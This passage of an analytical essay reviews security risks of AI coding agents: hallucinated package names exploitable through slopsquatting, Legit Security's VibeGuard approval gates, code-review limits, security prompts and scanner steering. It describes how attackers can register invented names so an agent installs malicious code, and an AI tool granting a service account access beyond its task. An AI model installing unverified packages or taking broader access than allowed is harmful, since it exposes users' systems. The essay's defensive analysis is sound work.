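| 20 | 36% | 50% |
| 50 | 67% | 82% |
| 100 | 89% | 97% |

At the higher rate, a developer has an even chance of meeting an invented package within 20 answers, if the answers are independent. Spracklen and colleagues took 500 prompts that had produced an invented name and ran each one ten more times. In 43% of cases the same name came back every time, and in 39% it never came back. Answers to the same prompt are therefore not independent, and the estimate doesn't apply to a developer who asks the same question 20 times.

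Developers also differ in what they ask for. Suppose half of them use only famous packages and never see an invented one, while the other half get one in 6.8% of answers, so the average is still 3.4%. After 20 answers, about 76% of the second group will have seen at least one, but that is only 38% of all developers, compared with the 50% in the table. The expected number of bad answers is still 0.68 per developer, but fewer developers get them. This repetition helps an attacker, because a name that keeps coming back is more useful to register than one that appears once.

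Encountering an invented package name is much more common than being attacked through one. Churilov checked 2,282 invented names and found that 25 of them, or about 1%, had been registered within roughly six months. One of those packages contained known malware and two were empty. Churilov did not inspect the other 22, and researchers may have registered some of them to keep attackers from using the names. If 3.4% of answers include an invented name, and registered names come up about as often as the rest, roughly 4 answers in 10,000 would name an invented package that someone has since registered.

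That estimate leaves out names that attackers had used before the test began. The models also suggested at least 23 packages that had contained malware and that PyPI or npm had since removed. All five of Churilov's models invented the same 104 names, although the registries' rules prevent outsiders from registering some of them. A malicious package under one of the others could reach developers who use different companies' assistants.

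Churilov did not test coding agents, which may invent fewer packages because they can look up a package before using it. But TrendAI's *Slopsquatting When AI Agents Hallucinate Malicious Packages* describes an advanced agent that made up a plausible package, and the error showed up only when the build failed. If an attacker had already registered the name, the build might have succeeded, and an agent with permission to install packages could have run the malicious code before anyone saw the name.

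## Caspi's recommendations for review, scanning and guardrails

Most of Caspi's advice fits one sequence, which starts before anyone asks an assistant for code. The first two steps, which he gave CIO Influence, are to find out where the company uses AI and to set a usage policy early. The summary of his webinar, Legit Security's *Hard to handle*, adds that many companies don't know which models and MCP servers their developers use, or which parts of their code came from AI. The inventory has to come first because a rule about approved agents has little effect if nobody knows which agents are running.

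Caspi also recommends threat modelling specific to AI. At the online shop, that could mean asking whether the assistant sends source code to an outside provider, or whether an agent can reach the live customer database. These questions cover only the AI tools, so the shop would still need an ordinary threat model of the order-history page.

The next step is to build security in while the code is being written. Legit's MCP server was one way to do this. By August 2026 Legit was also giving its agents "security skills", packaged instructions that an agent loads for a particular kind of work. Part of Caspi's argument in Legit Security's *Secure Fast, Not Slow* is that checking code as it is written saves time and computing. If checks run only after the agent submits its code, the agent has to fix and resubmit the code each time the pipeline flags a flaw.

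Caspi wants a person to see a message and decide before an agent deletes code, alters a database or touches a live system. Finished code still goes through scanners, and someone then has to choose what to fix, which Caspi told CIO Influence is the real difficulty. For example, a flaw on a shop's public order page should be fixed before the same flaw in a script that only two employees can run. In an April 2025 post, Legit Security described an AI-assisted risk score for this ranking. Legit also reported that AI had cut false alarms from its secrets scanner by up to 92%. It didn't report how many real secrets the AI wrongly filters out, which a customer would also need to know.

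### What Legit learned from using VibeGuard

Legit built the technology behind VibeGuard for its own engineers before selling it. One early control stopped developers from sharing credentials with AI tools. But an agent sometimes needs a token to call an internal service or query a test database, and the control gave developers no safe way to supply one. Caspi says some developers deleted the control, some complained, and others put keys in places that were less safe than before so the agent could continue.

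Caspi concluded that "if you don't provide a golden path, AI will find a dangerous one", although in his own example the developers found the dangerous path. The lesson is still sensible, because people under pressure to finish a job will get around a control that makes the job impossible. Legit now lets a developer choose one credential and pass it to the agent for a single session, using the operating system's password store.

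Limiting a credential to one session restricts how long the agent has it, but not what the agent can do with it. If the shop's database password allows deletion, the agent can delete records until the session ends, so the shop should also give the agent an account that can only read. *The VibeSec Reckoning* (Koul, Moss and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem at the consultancy Thoughtworks, where an AI tool gave a service account a role that could have given it access to databases and other resources the task didn't need. The team noticed before running the code. The paper also recommended making "the secure path the easy path", about two months before Caspi's post. This gives his rule some independent support, although it too comes from one team's experience.

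Legit's product is more restrictive than Caspi's language suggests. Legit Security (2026) quoted him in the VibeGuard 2.0 release as favouring "enhancing agents rather than blocking", but the same release advertises that VibeGuard blocks dangerous operations and stops users from bypassing it. A company can reasonably block a few actions and make the rest easy, but that is a weaker position than Caspi's statement that the goal is never to block developers. Protection against tampering would stop developers from deleting the control, but not from pasting a key somewhere else.

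Caspi's evidence is that VibeGuard has gated hundreds of operations at Legit, and that engineers say almost daily that a message prevented real damage. Some messages probably did, but the gated operations may include harmless ones that developers went on to approve, and Caspi doesn't count the harmful ones that went through without a message. There was also no comparison group, and without VibeGuard the engineers might have noticed some of the mistakes themselves or restored the lost code from the repository. Legit could learn much more by turning the messages on for only half its teams and comparing how much damage each half had to repair.

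Legit also can't yet identify code that reached its pipeline without passing through VibeGuard's controls, so the trial can't measure how often developers avoided the tool altogether. Caspi says Legit is still working on this.

*VibeGuard* (Xie, 2026) describes a tool that has the same name as Legit's product but is unrelated to it. Xie's tool checks a software package just before publication for files that should stay private. Its test results are not evidence about Legit's product.

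### Can people still review the code?

Caspi doubts human code review partly because of the time it takes. He reports "dozens" of pull requests an hour. If there were 24, and each took 15 minutes to read, six people would have to read code full-time. The 15 minutes is only an assumption, but few companies would pay for six full-time reviewers.

The other part is whether people notice flaws in code that an AI tool wrote for them. The best-known early evidence is *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (Perry, Srivastava and colleagues, 2022), which compared 33 people who had an assistant based on OpenAI's Codex with 14 who did not. The five tasks included encrypting text, signing a message and adding a row to a database. The assisted group wrote secure answers less often on four of the five. Only 3% of that group signed the message securely, compared with 21% of the others.

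The assisted group nevertheless rated their answers as more secure, on average, on every task. Participants who trusted the assistant more also tended to give less secure answers. On a task about restricting access to files, assisted participants with insecure answers rated their trust in the assistant at 4.0 on average, compared with 1.5 for those with secure answers.

The study was small, and its evidence on security is weaker than its abstract suggests. Perry and colleagues write that 36% of the assisted group and 7% of the control group produced code open to SQL injection, but in their results table the control group's figure is 21%. The control group had 14 people, so 7% is one person and 21% is three, and with three the gap could easily be due to chance. When they combined all the tasks and adjusted for experience, the difference between the groups narrowly missed the usual threshold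 for statistical significance. Most participants were students, and the assistant is now several generations old.

A larger and more recent experiment did not find the same harm. In *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026) had 159 developers, most of them freelancers, build part of a small website. One group used no AI, another used the free version of Google's Gemini and the third used the paid version. The researchers scored each submission for five common kinds of flaw and found no significant difference between the groups. More experienced programmers wrote more secure code. The researchers asked everyone to pay attention to security, which may have helped all three groups, and the study was too small to detect a minor difference.

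Both experiments tested people writing code with help, whereas Caspi is worried about people approving code that an agent wrote. Glas and colleagues cite interviews in which developers were confident they could catch an assistant's mistakes, but their performance did not match that confidence. *Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) identifies 675 pull requests that concerned security among more than 33,000 by coding agents. Even these introduced recurring weaknesses, including injection flaws. The quality of an agent's explanation had little effect on whether reviewers accepted the change, in contrast to earlier findings for human pull requests.

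None of these studies measures the share of flaws that a reviewer catches in an agent's code. Caspi is probably right that Legit can't rely on people reading everything, but reading can still help. Perry and colleagues found that 87% of the secure answers in the assisted group involved significant edits to the assistant's suggestions. A company with limited reviewing time could spend it on changes to logins, payments and permissions.

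### What happens when output triples

The number of flaws a team releases is roughly:

flaws released = changes × flaws per change × share of flaws missed

Suppose the shop's team makes 200 changes a week, one change in 20 contains a flaw, and reviewers miss 40% of the flaws. The team then releases 200 × 0.05 × 0.4 = 4 flaws a week. The table shows what could happen after the team adopts coding agents. All the numbers are invented.

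| Situation | Changes per week | Flaws per change | Share missed | Flaws released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before agents | 200 | 0.05 | 40% | 4 |
| Output triples | 600 | 0.05 | 40% | 12 |
| Output triples and reviewers rush | 600 | 0.05 | 60% | 18 |
| Output triples and review improves | 600 | 0.05 | 13% | 4 |

To keep the number of missed flaws at four a week, reviewers would have to catch 87% of flaws instead of 60%, while reading three times as much. The team could also reduce the number of flaws per change, which is what Caspi's security skills are for. But if the agents' changes are longer than the old ones, each may contain more flaws.

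### Do security prompts work?

*From Preventive to Reactive* (2026), a study of 15 professional engineers based on interviews and observation, gives a good reason to try these recommendations. It found that assistants leave out security constraints unless someone asks for them.

Andročec (2026), in *The Effect of Security-Focused Prompts on Reported Findings*, tested a single paragraph of security requirements. Claude Code and Codex each built 100 web applications twice, with and without the paragraph. The paragraph cut the average number of scanner findings from about 20 per application to between 13 and 14, with similar reductions for both tools. Serious findings in the applications' own code fell from 103 to 54. If the shop's team got the same reduction of about a third, its 12 weekly flaws would become 8. That may be optimistic, because most of the improvement was in settings such as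 security headers, and nobody confirmed that an attacker could exploit the findings.

The paragraph also roughly doubled the number of packages the applications declared. Serious warnings about packages rose from 198 to 344, although the number of warnings per package did not rise. Some of the added packages were unnecessary. Among Node.js applications whose descriptions mentioned no users or logins, 95% of the versions with the paragraph included a login or session package, compared with 45% of those without it. Andročec traced the extra warnings to three packages, and the 12 applications that used only alternatives to them had no serious warnings. A prompt that names approved packages might therefore prevent many of the extra warnings, but Andročec noticed the pattern afterwards and did not test such a prompt.

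Prompts have helped less when agents change existing software. In the SusVibes benchmark, Zhao and colleagues had the agent choose likely weaknesses from a list and then write the feature with those in mind. Across 186 tasks, secure, working solutions rose from 11.8% to 14.5%, but working solutions overall fell from 57.0% to 50.0%. Even when the researchers told the agent which type of flaw to avoid, only 15.1% of its solutions were both secure and working.

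Existing code can also make a security prompt less effective. *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases* (2026) found that agents tend to match the security of nearby code, as the early Copilot did, and that telling them to follow existing conventions makes this tendency stronger. A company that tells its agents to follow its house style could therefore spread vulnerabilities already in its code.

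*SecureVibe* (2026) found that GPT 5.6 Sol's secure solutions included relevant security planning, coding and testing more often than its insecure ones did. This is only a correlation, but it suggests that Legit's skills should require agents to test for specific attacks as well as to be cautious.

### Scanner feedback and its cost

Caspi also wants security tools to run while the agent writes. Lunghi, Djire and colleagues (2026), in *Static Analysis Guidance for Secure LLM Code Generation*, tested a version of this called Steering, in which a static analyser checks the program after each new line. If it raises an alert, the system removes the flagged line and everything after it, adds the alert to the prompt and lets the model continue.

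The table compares Steering with ordinary generation for DeepSeek-V4.1-flash, the only one of their three models that benefited, and includes the SusVibes results.

| Test | Secure and working | Working |
|---|---|---|
| SusVibes, agent chooses likely flaws | 11.8% → 14.5% | 57.0% → 50.0% |
| SusVibes, researchers name the flaw | 11.8% → 15.1% | 57.0% → 55.4% |
| Steering on RiskyPy | 52.5% → 64.4% | 96.3% → 82.2% |
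| Steering on SecEvalPlus | 31.4% → 34.8% | 82.6% → 81.7% |
| Steering on BaxBench | 38.9% → 28.6% | 65.9% → 48.0% |

The best result came on RiskyPy, whose designers chose tasks that tend to trigger the analysers. Asking the model to criticise and revise its own work without an analyser did almost as well, at 63.5%. On SecEvalPlus the small gain was not statistically significant, and the analysers flagged at most 5.6% of the programs that worked but were insecure. On BaxBench, following the analyser's alerts could do harm. The tests required each server to accept outside connections, which one of the analyser's rules flags as dangerous. In 79 of 83 cases the models followed the alert and removed the setting that allowed these connections, even though the prompt told them to put the task first.

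The evidence partly supports Caspi's point about cost. On RiskyPy, Steering generated 1.7 times as much text as ordinary generation, while a method that repaired finished programs in repeated rounds generated 9.8 times as much. But Lunghi and colleagues also found that, with DeepSeek, Steering took longer than a repair loop using the same analyser because it stopped to check every line.

Scanning finished code has limits too. *Persistent Human Feedback, LLMs, and Static Analyzers for Secure Code Generation* (Firouzi and Ghafari, 2026) compared two popular analysers with human judgements of 1,080 programs written by GPT-4o. CodeQL found 34% of the vulnerable programs and Semgrep 54%. The results imply that running both would find about 58%. Nearly half of Semgrep's alerts were false, which supports Caspi's complaint about noise and his emphasis on ranking.

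A scanner that misses half the flaws is still useful. If Semgrep caught 54% of the flaws that got past the shop's reviewers, the 12 released each week would fall to about 5.5. If a prompt also cut flaws by a third, the number would fall to 3.7, slightly lower than before the team adopted agents. The actual gain would be smaller, because scanners and reviewers probably catch many of the same obvious flaws. Still, the calculation supports combining the measures, as Caspi recommends, over using any one of them alone.

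### Approval requests and who is responsible

Approval messages work only if people read them. A developer who would probably stop and think about two a week may start approving them out of habit at fifty a day. Legit has not published how many messages each developer gets or how often developers approve them. The near-daily thanks suggest that Legit's engineers were still reading them in August 2026, but that could change as agents do more of the work.

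One remedy is to ask the developer to approve only rare actions that are hard to reverse, and to use automatic limits for the rest. Koul and colleagues argue that human judgement is essential but should not be the only control, and that fixed checks should stop unsafe code whatever the agent or its user does. At the shop, the database could refuse every deletion requested by the agent's account, even if a tired developer clicks "approve". Such a block is a better safeguard than a message for any action the agent never needs to take.

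These measures leave most of the work to the companies that use AI tools. *Cybersecurity Risks of AI-Generated Code* (Ji, Jun and colleagues, 2024), a report for Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, argues that responsibility should not rest on users alone. It calls for AI developers to remove known vulnerable code from training data and to test models for security as well as performance. It also calls for companies that build coding tools to include checks and suggest fixes, and for government bodies such as the US cybersecurity agency CISA to help set expectations. Large companies may catch flaws with their existing review processes, but small ones may lack the money or staff.

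Caspi could fairly reply that a company can't wait for its suppliers and will always have to make some decisions itself. A model developer can make parameterised queries the default, but it can't know who at the shop should see a customer's orders. Caspi also writes that the AI tool itself needs "to care about security", though the remedy he describes is a set of skills that the company using the tool has to distribute and enforce.

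The case for moving more of the work to suppliers is strongest where one change would help everyone. Andročec's paragraph did not refer to any particular company, and it improved the output of both tools. If Anthropic and OpenAI built similar requirements into their products and avoided the unnecessary packages, a small shop would benefit without knowing what to ask for. Customers would still have to review decisions specific to their business, and Glas and colleagues report that many organisations have not agreed who should do that.
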